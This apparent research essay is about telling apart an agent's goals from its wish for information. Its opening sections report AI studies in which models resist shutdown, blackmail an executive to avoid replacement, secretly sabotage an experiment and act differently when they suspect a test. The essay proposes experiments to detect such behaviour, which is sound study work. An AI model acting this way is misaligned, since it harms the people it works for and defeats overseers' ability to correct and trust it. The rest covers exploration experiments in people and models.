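Stating the facts without giving an order would be a better test than making an order gradually firmer. A firmer order should reduce resistance whether it removes doubt or outweighs a preference, so that result would not settle the dispute. Researchers could instead tell the model that the machine will shut down at the next request, that the answers so far are safe, and that another program will solve the remaining problems. They could then offer a permitted way to postpone the shutdown and say that the user doesn't mind whether the model uses it. A model that values continuing to run would have a reason to postpone, however small $s$ is, while one that cares only about the user's wishes or the maths would not.

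Some models may use any option they are offered, so the experimenter needs a comparison prompt with an equally harmless option, such as postponing the deletion of an empty file. The evidence for a preference is the difference in how often the model uses the option under each prompt. The model also has to believe that the other program will do the work, so the experimenter needs a manipulation check to test whether it does.

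Another pair of prompts could distinguish a model's habit of finishing tasks from a preference to keep running. In the first, the model stops but another program finishes its task. In the second, the user cancels the task but keeps the model running on different work. A model that values its own continuation should object more to the first, and one that habitually finishes what it starts should object more to the second. If the model objects to neither, its earlier resistance probably came from doubt about what the user wanted.

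The experimenter could also change the definition of success without telling the model what to do, for instance by stating that a run that ends in shutdown counts as complete. If this worked as well as a direct order, doubt about success would be the more likely cause. If only the order worked, something else was probably competing with it. The test is imperfect because a model may take the definition as a hint to shut down.

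In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compared runs where a shortcut helped with the task to runs where it didn't. When the policy permitted the shortcut, models used it about 17 times in 210 runs if it helped and only about once if it didn't. This suggests that models used the shortcut mostly because it helped with the task, but only some of the tasks involved shutdown.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) contains the closest existing test of what an agent does when it is given facts but no order. Sixteen models played an email agent at a fictional company. In one version, the agent had no assigned goal and learned that a better model with the same priorities would replace it that day. It also learned of an executive's affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 86 of 100 runs, while GPT-4.1 never did. With no threat of replacement and no conflict of goals, no model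 blackmailed anyone.

Uncertainty about which of two instructions took priority can't explain the 86%, because the prompt gave the models no goal that replacement would obstruct. But self-preservation is only one of the remaining explanations. Some models doubted that the replacement shared their priorities, and others reasoned that replacing them would harm the company. Anthropic suspects a combination of causes, including the models' distrust of the set-up. It also designed the scenario to make blackmail look like the only effective response.

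In another version, which added a conflict of goals, explicitly telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. The instruction clearly prohibited the act but did not specify that it outranked the assigned goal, so it left the same doubt about priority that Google DeepMind removed. These results are for models from 2025. According to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

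### Doubt about whether the scenario is real

A model may interpret its instructions correctly and still be uncertain whether the whole situation is a test. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. With an advance warning, this rose to 89% of failures, but Gemini failed far less often, so such failures fell from about 31% to 14% of all runs. The researchers classified the model's reasoning only when it failed, so we can't tell from these figures whether this suspicion made failure more likely.

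Such doubts can make a whole evaluation hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

One response is to sort runs by what the model says it believes. Anthropic added a notice to its blackmail scenario telling Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and that it should first consider which. In 500 runs, the model's conclusions were as follows:

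| Stated conclusion | Share of runs | Blackmail within that group |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not reported |

This is a large difference, but the experimenters did not assign runs to the groups. A model already inclined to blackmail may be more likely to conclude that the threat is real. Or a detail the model focused on in some runs, such as the deadline, may have affected both its conclusion and its action. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its behaviour.

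The notice itself seems to have had a strong effect. Even if every run in which the model reached no conclusion had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with 86% and 96% in the two versions Anthropic reports without the notice. Anthropic suggests that models normally assume a scenario is real unless something prompts them to question it. But the rate was well below both figures even in runs that the model called real, so asking the question may have made the model more cautious whatever it concluded.

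Lynch and colleagues (2026) found a different result in a smaller example. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent in a fictional laboratory and could secretly sabotage an experiment it had objected to. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in an evaluation and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. The researchers consider this small difference weak evidence either way. A model that suspects a test may behave well to pass it, but it may also misbehave because it thinks the researchers want to see misbehaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) examines the second possibility. Sorting runs by stated suspicion can't separate these motives, and their effects could partly cancel out.

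Assigning the belief at random avoids self-selected groups. The experimenter tells some copies of the model that the scenario is an evaluation, tells others that it is not, and keeps everything else the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried this with a model whose output contains a marker more often when the scenario seems to be an evaluation. Adding "evaluation" to the system prompt made the marker more frequent, and saying that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated it. Saying that it was a deployment had a much weaker effect. A deployed model can also be under evaluation, so this wording removed only some of the model's uncertainty.

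Random assignment shows the effect of being told the scenario is real, which may differ from the effect of believing it. Suppose that among copies told the scenario is real, 70% believe it is real and 45% blackmail, while among copies told it is a test, 20% believe it is real and 20% blackmail. The difference is 50 percentage points in belief and 25 in blackmail. Dividing 25 by 50 suggests that believing the scenario is real raises the blackmail rate by 50 percentage points among the copies whose belief changed. This calculation assumes that the statement affects behaviour only through the belief, and that it makes no copy believe the opposite of what it is told. The first assumption is doubtful, because a model told that it is in a test may also take this as permission to play a part.

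Researchers can instead try to change the belief by altering the model's internal activations, a method called steering, but the same difficulty arises. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the activation pattern used for steering may overlap with patterns that directly control refusal or other safety behaviour. If so, a change in behaviour would not show that the model's belief about being tested caused it.

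Some scenarios are also hard to make believable by any method. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. More realistic simulated users and tools can reduce suspicion of the environment, but suspicion of the task may be unavoidable when the task is so consequential that nobody would yet give it to a model. A well-informed model then has good reason to doubt that the situation is real, even if the prompt states that it is.

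## Making information free, costly or useless

The controls so far are all meant to change what the agent knows about the world or its task, and they fail if the agent misreads, overlooks or disbelieves what the experimenter gives it. An experimenter can avoid much of this problem by leaving the agent uncertain and changing its incentive to find out. In the two-door example, the agent keeps its even odds ($p = 0.5$), and the experimenter changes how much the agent loses by looking at the lamp, or what it can do with the answer.

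At even odds, opening a door without looking is worth 5. If the lamp is free, looking first is worth 10, so the apple-seeker looks. The lamp-lover also looks, and an agent with nothing better to do might too, so a visit to a free lamp reveals little about the agent's goal. If using the lamp carries a penalty of 6, looking first is worth only 4, and the apple-seeker should open a door without looking.

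### The most an apple-seeker would pay

Suppose the apple-seeker is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average number of points. It should look as long as the price $c$ is below the value of the lamp's information, which is still $10 - 10p$. This value is highest at even odds, where it equals 5. So if an agent understands that one door hides the apple and the other hides nothing, being unusually unsure where the apple is can't explain why it pays more than 5. This is an advantage over disclosure, where an apple-seeker that distrusts the experimenter can behave just like a lamp-lover.

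Paying less than 5 is harder to interpret. The lamp-lover values the light at 3 and doesn't care about apples, so it stops looking once the price passes 3, while the apple-seeker continues up to 5. An observer who assumed that the agent who pays more for the lamp likes it more would mistake each agent for the other.

The experimenter can solve this problem by making the information useless. A coin toss assigns the agent a door, and the agent receives whatever is behind it. The lamp still shows where the apple is, but the agent can't use this information to choose a door. The agent gets 5 on average if it doesn't look and $5 - c$ if it does. The lamp's instrumental value (its value as a means to a better choice) is therefore zero, and an apple-seeker should not look if $c > 0$.

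| Agent | Highest price it pays if it chooses the door | Highest price it pays if its door is already assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only the apple | 5 | 0 |
| Wants only the light, which is worth 3 to it | 3 | 3 |
| Wants the apple, and also values the light at 3 | 8 | 3 |

The right-hand column measures how much the agent values the lamp for reasons other than choosing well. Subtracting it from the left-hand column gives the instrumental value, as long as the two kinds of value add up. But the right-hand column doesn't show what those reasons are. An agent that has no interest in light but values knowing the apple's location at 3 would produce the same figures as the agent in the bottom row, and so would an agent that wants to learn its outcome a little sooner.

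In *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, Artemov and Pan (2026) ran a laboratory experiment in which the usefulness of information varied in a similar way. Three participants competed for places at two schools. School A had one seat, worth 30 Australian dollars. School B had room for everyone, and a place there was worth either 40 or 10 dollars to each participant, with equal probability. Before applying, participants could pay to learn what School B was worth to them.

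Suppose a participant who applies to School A gets in with probability $q$ and otherwise goes to School B. Without the information, applying to A is the better choice and is worth $30q + 25(1-q)$, or $25 + 5q$. With the information, the participant chooses B when B is worth 40 and applies to A when B is worth 10, which is worth $25 + 10q$ on average. The information is therefore worth $5q$ dollars, which is 5 dollars if the participant is certain to get into A and nothing if they have no chance.

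People do not follow this rule exactly. Artemov and Pan found that even when participants knew more about their chances of admission, their decisions about whether to buy the information still differed from the theoretical optimum. This was partly because participants responded poorly to those chances, even when the experimenters stated them directly. Someone who paid for the information despite having no chance of a place at School A might therefore have misjudged its usefulness rather than been curious.

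### Other reasons to overpay

An apple-seeker that dislikes risk may also pay more than 5 for the lamp. Suppose it values $x$ points at $\sqrt{x}$, so that each extra point matters less than the one before. Opening a door at random is then worth half of $\sqrt{10}$, which is the same to the agent as 2.5 points for certain. It will pay up to 7.5 for the lamp, since it will still have at least 2.5 points left. If the price is 6, it looks every time, even though it doesn't value the light itself.

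To test for this, the experimenter can take the lamp away and offer a choice between 4 certain points and one unseen door. The payoffs are the same as when the lamp was offered at a price of 6. If the agent takes the 4 points about as often as it paid for the lamp, its attitude to risk is enough to explain the payments. If it paid for the lamp but prefers the unseen door to 4 certain points, it either values something about the lamp or misjudged what the lamp was worth.

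Dislike of ambiguity has a similar effect. People and other agents may avoid a gamble with unknown odds even if they would accept it at known odds. An agent that doesn't know how the experimenter placed the apple might treat whichever door it chooses as having only a 30% chance of hiding the apple. Opening a door is then worth 3, and the agent will pay up to 7 to look. The experimenter can weaken this explanation by tossing a coin in front of the agent to place the apple. The assigned door also helps check both explanations. Paying for the lamp makes the agent worse off whether or not its door has the apple, so neither dislike of risk nor dislike of ambiguity gives it a reason to pay.

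An agent may also draw conclusions from the price itself. If it must pay 6 to look, it may conclude that the experimenter considers the lamp important, or that something unpleasant is behind the wrong door. If it expects a penalty of 6 there, opening a door at random is worth $(10-6)/2 = 2$, so it should be willing to pay up to 8 to look. Drawing the price at random in front of the agent prevents these inferences. The experimenter can then also ask the agent for the highest price it would accept, and the agent buys the look at the drawn price only if that price is no higher than its stated limit. An agent that understands this procedure has no reason to misstate its limit, since it may miss a look it wants if the limit is too low, or have to overpay if it is too high.

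A more basic doubt with language models is whether points that exist only in a prompt affect their choices. To test this, the experimenter can offer a model two identical lamps, one priced at 1 point and the other at 6. If the model uses the more expensive lamp as often as the cheaper one, it is ignoring the prices, so its willingness to pay 6 points in another trial is not evidence of a strong preference.

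### Free information and information that arrives anyway

A lamp with no price may still take effort to reach. If the agent dislikes the detour as much as losing a point, the nominally free lamp has an effective price of 1. The agent must also notice the lamp and understand what it is for. In experiments by Engländer and colleagues, language models only had to run one command to open complete solutions, but many left them unopened.

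In disclosure, the experimenter instead announces the lamp's reading before every choice. The agent learns the apple's location without doing anything, so a trip to the lamp no longer has any instrumental value. Disclosure separates an apple-seeker from a lamp-lover only if looking at the lamp reduces the agent's score. Otherwise, an informed apple-seeker gets 10 points whether or not it looks, so it may still glance at the lamp on its way to the door.

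Information may also arrive after the agent has acted. Suppose an agent that opens the wrong door can try the other one at a loss of $k$ points. Opening a door at once is then worth $10 - k/2$ on average, while looking at the lamp first, at a loss of 1 point, is worth 9. The apple-seeker should look first only if $k$ is more than 2. If $k$ is less than 2, it does better to open a door and learn from the result where the apple is.

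Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that applies this reasoning to ambiguous requests. It estimates how well it would do after asking a clarifying question, subtracts an adjustable penalty for troubling the user, and compares the result with how well it would do by acting immediately. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, the assistant often calculated that asking first had no benefit. Someone who saw only that it had stopped asking might wrongly conclude that it was no longer trying to do what the user meant.

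### What a refusal reveals

An agent that refuses to look when looking is easy may already know the answer. *In Pursuit of Knowledge* (Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger, 2021) tested whether four- and five-year-olds reason this way. An experimenter introduced two puppets, a strong one that could lift boxes easily and one that struggled. Both declined an offer to lift a box and see what was under it. The experimenter then told the children that one puppet had already known what was there, and asked which one. Of 48 children, 36 (75%) chose the strong puppet.

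In another experiment, both puppets agreed to lift the box, and the children had to say which one had really wanted to know what was underneath. This time 32 of 48 (67%) chose the weak puppet, which had worked harder to find out.

The children might simply have thought that strong puppets know more. In control versions, Aboody and colleagues asked the same questions without first offering either puppet a chance to lift the box. In the version about knowledge, 16 of 24 children still chose the strong puppet, which is not reliably different from the 75% in the main experiment. That result alone is little evidence that the children considered the effort of looking. The version about desire gives stronger evidence, because only 10 of 24 children chose the weak puppet, a significantly lower share than in the main experiment. A combined analysis of all four experiments favoured reasoning about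 effort over the simpler rule by a factor of about 20, although the rule fitted better under some assumptions about how often children answer correctly.

The experiments also ruled out some explanations by telling the children that one puppet knew, or that one puppet wanted to know. An observer of a real agent isn't told these things. An agent that refuses a free look may know the answer, have no interest in it, or not realise that looking would help. Aboody and colleagues add that an anxious person may keep checking for a wallet that they know is there, while a careless person leaves the house without checking. They didn't test whether children distinguish wanting information for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. The assigned door addresses that distinction, and it would be easy to build a version for children in which a puppet exerts itself to look under a box even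 though nothing it finds could change what it receives.

### Prices for language model agents

Several recent experiments with language models attach prices to tests, searches or questions. The closest to the two-door example is in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), where one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The model can open a box to check it, which multiplies its eventual reward by $\gamma$, or commit to a box and end the game. If there were only two boxes, checking either one would reveal where the prize is, so a $\gamma$ of 0.9 would be equivalent to a price of 1 in the two-door example, and a $\gamma$ of 0.4 to a price of 6.

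The researchers compared the choices of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a rule that commits to the likeliest box if its probability is above $\gamma$ and otherwise checks it:

| What the model received | Games that matched the rule | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No odds, no written reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No odds, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| The odds for each box, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
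| The odds for each box, with reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |

As stated, the rule is exact for two boxes, but following it with three can lead to too much checking. If all three are equally likely and $\gamma$ is 0.45, committing at once is worth 0.33, while checking one box first is worth at most 0.30. The match rates therefore measure agreement with a good rule rather than optimal play. Even so, the results show how badly an observer could misjudge a model that checks too much or too little. The model's reward was the same in all four conditions, but its behaviour depended on whether it had the odds and took the time to use them.

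Models also responded only weakly to penalties for gathering information in more realistic tasks. In one, the model could answer a factual question from memory or first retrieve a document, with a penalty for retrieval that varied from question to question. Always retrieving gave 57.8% correct answers and never retrieving gave 22.6%, so for a typical question retrieval was worthwhile only when $\gamma$ was above about 0.39. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B retrieved for 97.7% of questions, whether the penalty was high or low. With reasoning on, it retrieved for 61.4%, but its choices still depended only weakly on the penalty. Ding and colleagues found that it tended to answer directly if it could produce a plausible answer from memory and to retrieve otherwise.

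In the other task, the model had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test its assumptions first or run its code and see whether it worked. The researchers trained one version on a reward that included a penalty for each action. Both this version and the untrained model tested before running any code, whatever the relative penalties. When the researchers gave the model estimated probabilities for each format, it sometimes ran code first, and did so less often as the penalty for running code rose relative to the penalty for testing.

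Any agent can find it hard to judge what information is worth. In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) saved a model's state partway through a question and continued from it several times, either allowing more web searches or requiring an answer from what the model already had. Across 400 questions, allowing searches raised the share of correct answers from 69.4% to 73.6% and the average number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) from 1,069 to 6,829. If a correct answer is worth 1, searching every time breaks even when a thousand tokens are worth about 0.007. But the benefit varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21.4 percentage points, and forecasts based on past runs explained less than 2% of this variation. An agent may therefore search when it shouldn't because it can't tell which searches will help.

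The method of Ning and colleagues would be useful for goal inference because it measures what a search is worth to a particular agent without relying on the agent's own choice. However, they applied the token prices only when scoring the recorded runs, so the results can't show whether the model would have searched less if searching had been expensive.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that weighs the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it, and reports the largest improvements where that effort is high. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their assistant with ordinary reasoning models, which asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. The extra reasoning may have resolved some of the models' uncertainty or made them overconfident in a guess about what the user meant, and the number of questions alone does not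 show which.

In *The Curious Language Model*, Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025) use a different rule, which scores each action by its expected reduction in uncertainty minus a weighted cost. When the door is already assigned, the lamp has no instrumental value, but at even odds it removes all uncertainty about the apple. An agent that follows the uncertainty rule and tracks the apple's location should therefore pay for the lamp if the price is low enough, while one that follows the value-of-information rule should not. Running both agents through the experiment would show whether the test can detect an interest in information that the designers know is there.

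All these studies take the agent's goal as given and measure how efficiently it pursues that goal. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) instead use costs and rewards to infer what models prefer. They placed Anthropic's models in a virtual environment with four rooms, each with letters of one kind: the model's favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks, or criticism. The models explored first freely, then with costs and rewards attached. Their behaviour often agreed with the preferences they had stated, though more clearly in some models and conditions than in others.

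The researchers began each session with a tour in which the model read the first 25 words of every letter and wrote down what each room seemed to be about. The tour reduces the chance that a model enters a room just to find out what is there. But the model still doesn't know how each letter continues, so if it gives something up to read more, it may like the topic or just want to know the rest. Letting it read every letter in full beforehand would help to separate these two motives, since it would then have a reason to go back only if it liked the topic.

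### The Horizon Task

A choice can provide both a reward and information, with no separate lamp. In psychology, a standard way to change the usefulness of such information is the Horizon Task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014. A participant plays many short games, each with two slot machines that have different average payouts. The participant's aim is to win as many points as possible. Each game has the following steps:

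1. The experimenter dictates the first four choices. In half-and-half games, the participant plays each machine twice. In unequal games, the participant plays one machine once and the other three times.
2. The participant sees the payout of each of these plays. Payouts vary around each machine's average with a standard deviation of 8 points, so four plays leave real doubt about which machine is better.
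3. The participant then makes either one free choice or six, and knows in advance which it will be. This number is the horizon.

The experimenter dictates these choices so that how familiar a machine is doesn't depend on how well it has paid. People choosing freely play the better-looking machine more often, so the less familiar machine would usually be the one that had paid less, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether a participant chose it to learn about it or for some other reason.

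The main comparison concerns only the first free choice, when participants have the same information whether they have one choice left or six. A participant with six left who discovers a better machine can play it five more times, but a participant with one left cannot use anything that choice reveals, just as the lamp is useless once the door is assigned.

This design separates two ways of exploring. Directed exploration appears in the unequal games, as an increase from the short horizon to the long one in how often people choose the machine they have seen less. Random exploration appears in the half-and-half games, where neither machine has more to teach. There it is an increase in how often people choose the machine with the lower average so far. The standard model of the task measures both:

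$$P(\text{choose } a) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\Delta R + \alpha\,\Delta I + B}{\eta}\right)}$$

$\Delta R$ is how many more points machine $a$ has given on average than the other machine. $\Delta I$ is 1 if $a$ is the less familiar machine, −1 if it is the more familiar one, and 0 if they are equally familiar. $B$ is any preference for the left or right side, and $\eta$ is the amount of noise in the choice. The information bonus, $\alpha$, is how many points the person is willing to give up to choose the less familiar machine. If $\alpha$ is 5 and the person has no side preference, they are equally likely to choose either machine when the less familiar one has given 5 points less on average.

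*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combined data from 1,392 participants aged 10 to 74, who had played 169,376 games in total. When six choices remained, the information bonus was clearly larger, and choices were clearly noisier in both the equal and the unequal games.

Noisier choices may still follow a pattern that the simple model doesn't capture. To look for one, Luo and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network to predict the first free choice. If the extra variability at the long horizon had a hidden pattern, flexible networks should have predicted those choices almost as well as the short-horizon ones. But their average accuracy was 0.731 at the long horizon and 0.811 at the short one. A gap remained when the networks were given the participant's identity (0.759 against 0.819) and when they were given that participant's earlier games (0.730 against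 0.784).

These comparisons are not equally strong. Without the participants' identities, the networks did no better than the simple model, which scored 0.732 and 0.807, so they had found very little extra pattern at either horizon. Another test used only each participant's first game, to exclude habits developed during the experiment. In that test the networks did worse than the simple model at both horizons, probably because they had so few games to learn from. The test with identities is more convincing, because the networks improved on the simple model and the gap stayed at about 6 percentage points.

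In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining gap does not prove that the choices are truly random. A network can only find patterns in what the experimenters recorded, and they didn't record where participants looked, how much they fidgeted, or whether they were bored. For goal inference, it matters more that the noise changes with how useful information is. An observer who estimated the noise from short games might then see someone repeatedly choose the worse machine at the start of long games and wrongly conclude that the person liked it. According to the paper, random exploration can come close to the best possible performance if a player uses it well, so even an erratic player may care only about points.

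### What else changes with the horizon

The short games provide a baseline for attitudes unrelated to future choices. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out that subtracting this baseline controls for differences in how people feel about ambiguity. Someone who dislikes ambiguity may have an information bonus of −4 in the short games and 3 in the long ones. A researcher who looked only at the long games would record a bonus of 3, but making information useful raises the bonus by 7. The subtraction also removes the effect of a liking for novelty, which attracts people to the less familiar machine in both kinds of game.

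The subtraction works only if these attitudes are equally strong in short and long games, which is uncertain. In a long game, trying the unfamiliar machine makes later choices less ambiguous, so a person who dislikes ambiguity has an extra reason to try it early. Someone who enjoys variety may also switch machines more readily when they expect to play six times. Both effects would increase the measured bonus even if the person had no interest in using the information to earn points.

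Risk attitude can interfere less here than it did with the lamp, because both machines have the same spread of payouts. However, the less familiar machine's average payout is more uncertain, so a cautious person has some reason to avoid it when making a single choice. The subtraction removes this effect too if the person's caution doesn't depend on the horizon.

A small bonus may reflect impatience rather than a lack of interest in information. Information in the Horizon Task helps only with later choices, so an impatient person may give it little weight even if they understand exactly how useful it is. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* connects directed exploration to how people value later rewards compared with immediate ones. Directed and random exploration also seem to depend on partly different brain processes, since *A causal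 role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* reports that magnetic stimulation of one region affected only directed exploration.

The extra noise in long games could also come from carelessness, because each choice is a smaller part of the total and people may think less about it. Carelessness alone should have left all six choices about equally noisy. Luo and colleagues found that choices became more predictable towards the end, as one would expect if people explored less when they had less time to use what they learned. But participants also knew more about the machines by then, which would make the better one easier to recognise. And the last choice of a long game was still less predictable than the only choice of a short one, although participants had nothing to gain by exploring in either case.

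### Language models on the Horizon Task

Researchers have given language models written versions of the task since at least *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022). The models' scores need careful interpretation, because a model can win many points without exploring deliberately, or lose points despite exploring deliberately. *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (2023) measured regret, the reward a player loses by not choosing the better machine. Average regret was 2.33 for people and 7.21 for the LLaMA model. Fine-tuning on human choices reduced the model's regret to 2.38. The fine-tuned model is useful for predicting people's choices, and *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests a later model, Centaur, as a substitute participant on the same task. But a model trained to reproduce human choices may explore as people do without having any use for the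 information, so its choices are poor evidence of its own goals.

*CogBench* (2024), a set of psychological tests for language models, uses the horizon to measure both kinds of exploration. It classifies a first free choice in an unequal game as directed exploration if the model picks the machine it has seen less. A model might pick that machine at either horizon because it prefers the machine that the prompt mentions last, so the short games are as necessary for models as for people. The short games are also needed to interpret noise in a model's choices. *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (2023) varied both the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A high temperature makes choices noisier in short and long games alike, so only an increase in noise with the horizon would suggest that the model explores more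 when exploring is useful.

An experimenter who relies on a model's reasoning to tell whether it is exploring may credit it with searching for information that its choices do little to obtain. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared models' reasoning with their choices in a different setting, where they proposed successive batches of candidates to try. Another language model rated how strongly each piece of reasoning expressed an intention to explore. For reasoning models, these ratings had no correlation with how rare or novel the proposed candidates were, and only a weak one with how much new ground they covered. All three correlations became positive when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty. The models may have meant to explore but been unable to tell which candidates were informative.

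## Deterministic evaluation and the removal of exploration noise

In the Horizon Task, researchers have to estimate how much of a person's behaviour is noise. With a trained agent, they can usually remove this noise through deterministic evaluation, in which the agent always takes its top-ranked action. If the agent knows where the apple is but visits the lamp anyway during such an evaluation, the visit was not random.

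### Where the noise comes from

Many reinforcement learning agents explore with the epsilon-greedy rule, which picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action the agent values most. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 13.2*, point out that this rule picks very bad actions as often as promising ones that are not quite the best. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0 removes this random exploration.

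Even a small $\epsilon$ affects most episodes. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and there are four actions. A random pick lands on the top-ranked action a quarter of the time, so the chance of a non-greedy move at each step is $0.1 \times 3/4$, or 7.5%. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one such move is

$$1 - 0.925^{20} \approx 0.79$$

About 79% of episodes contain at least one move that the agent does not rank first, so an observer who looks for a purpose behind every odd move will often infer one that doesn't exist.

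Softmax choice is the formula for noisy rationality given earlier, usually written with a temperature $\tau = 1/\beta$, so lowering $\tau$ to 0 removes the noise. Language models apply the same formula to tokens. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature, converts them to probabilities, and samples a token from them. At temperature zero, it takes the token with the highest score. A language model agent may make hundreds of these draws before each action. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how one different token can lead to a different tool call, which changes the situation for every later decision.

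### What greedy choice leaves in place

Deterministic evaluation removes random exploration but not directed exploration. An agent that has learned to inspect before choosing will still inspect when it acts greedily. At even odds, for example, the apple-seeker's top-ranked action is to look at the lamp.

| Agent | Visits to the lamp at $\beta = 1$ | Visits when greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Apple-seeker at even odds | 96% | 100% |
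| Apple-seeker that knows where the apple is | 27% | 0% |
| Lamp-lover, in either case | 79% | 100% |

Greedy choice makes the test more decisive when the agent knows where the apple is, because one run is then enough to distinguish the two agents. But when the agent doesn't know, greedy choice removes the small difference that noise had left between them.

Some algorithms explore without randomness. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm for playing slot machines takes each machine's average payout so far, adds a bonus that shrinks the more often it has played that machine, and plays the machine with the highest total. It will sometimes choose a machine that has paid less on average because it has played that machine less often, and it will make the same choice in every rerun if the payouts are the same. To stop this exploration, the experimenter has to remove the bonus. That is reasonable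 if the bonus was only a training aid, but if the agent is meant to value information for its own sake, removing the bonus changes the goal that the experimenter is trying to infer.

Noise during training can also affect how an agent behaves in a greedy test. An agent that sometimes moved at random while it was learning may have found it safer to keep one square away from a pit. It no longer makes random moves in the test, but it may still take the longer route around the pit, and an observer could easily conclude that it wanted something along the way.

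### What exploratory choices reveal

Switching off the noise also discards information. Suppose an agent values two actions at 1.0 and 0.9 and chooses by softmax with a temperature of 0.1. It takes the better action 73% of the time and the other 27%. An observer who knows the temperature can recover the difference in value from these rates, since $0.1 \times \ln(73/27) \approx 0.1$. If the agent chooses greedily, it takes the better action every time, as it would if the other action were worthless, so the observer cannot tell a slight preference from a strong one.

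In the two-door example, an informed apple-seeker stops at the lamp only if it values the light at more than 1. If it values the light at 0.9, it never visits the lamp in greedy runs. When its actions are sampled at $\beta = 1$, the same agent visits the lamp 48% of the time, compared with 27% for an agent that wants only the apple, and about 90 runs of each would usually be enough to tell them apart. If the light were worth 1.1 instead, the greedy rate would rise from 0% to 100%, but the sampled rate would rise only to 52%.

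An observer can infer the strength of an agent's preferences from how often it chooses each action only if those frequencies depend on how much better it rates one action than another. An epsilon-greedy agent makes random moves at the same rate whether the alternatives are nearly as good as its favourite action or terrible. Removing this kind of noise from a trained agent therefore loses no information about how strongly it prefers its favourite.

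*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal et al., 2022) studies what an observer can learn from an agent that is still exploring, which it calls the inverse bandit problem. The agent plays several slot machines with unknown average payouts, and the observer sees which machine it plays each time but never what it wins. Once the agent has settled on the best machine, its choices reveal only that the others are worse, but its earlier choices can reveal how much worse they are.

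One algorithm they consider, successive elimination, plays all the machines in rotation and drops a machine once its average is clearly below the best. A bad machine goes early, while one that is almost as good as the best stays for a long time. For payouts between 0 and 1, the observer can estimate how far the dropped machine's average is below the best one's by

$$\hat{\Delta} = 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

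where $T$ is the total number of plays and $n$ is how often the algorithm played the machine before dropping it. If $T$ is 100,000 and the algorithm drops one machine after 400 plays and another after 1,600, the estimated gaps are 0.48 and 0.24. A similar method works for UCB. Guo and colleagues prove that the error in such estimates can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and that their methods come close to this limit. An agent that explores more therefore wins less but reveals more about its rewards. They also tested the UCB version on simulated searches among 20 ways of charging a battery, and its estimates of battery lifetime improved as the record of choices grew.

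Exploration doesn't always help the observer. An algorithm can play at random for a fixed period and then commit to whichever machine has paid best. Its random plays don't depend on the payouts, so they contain no information about the gaps between the machines' average payouts. The observer also has to know which algorithm the agent uses. Without the algorithm's exact settings, the observer can still tell that one machine falls twice as far short of the best machine as another does, but not how far short either falls. The formula also assumes that the agent plays only for payouts. An agent that enjoyed variety would drop poor machines later, and the observer would underestimate how much worse they were.

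Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the agent currently believes about the machines instead of their true payouts. This is closer to what goal inference needs, since an agent acts on its beliefs. They consider agents that choose at random in a way that depends on those beliefs. The best-known rule of this kind is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a plausible average payout for each machine and plays the one with the highest draw. The method uses a family of rules that approximate this and have an exact formula for the choice probabilities. In one of them, the difference between the agent's estimates for machines 1 and 2 is

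$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 = \sigma_1\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \sigma_2\,\Phi^{-1}(q_2)$$

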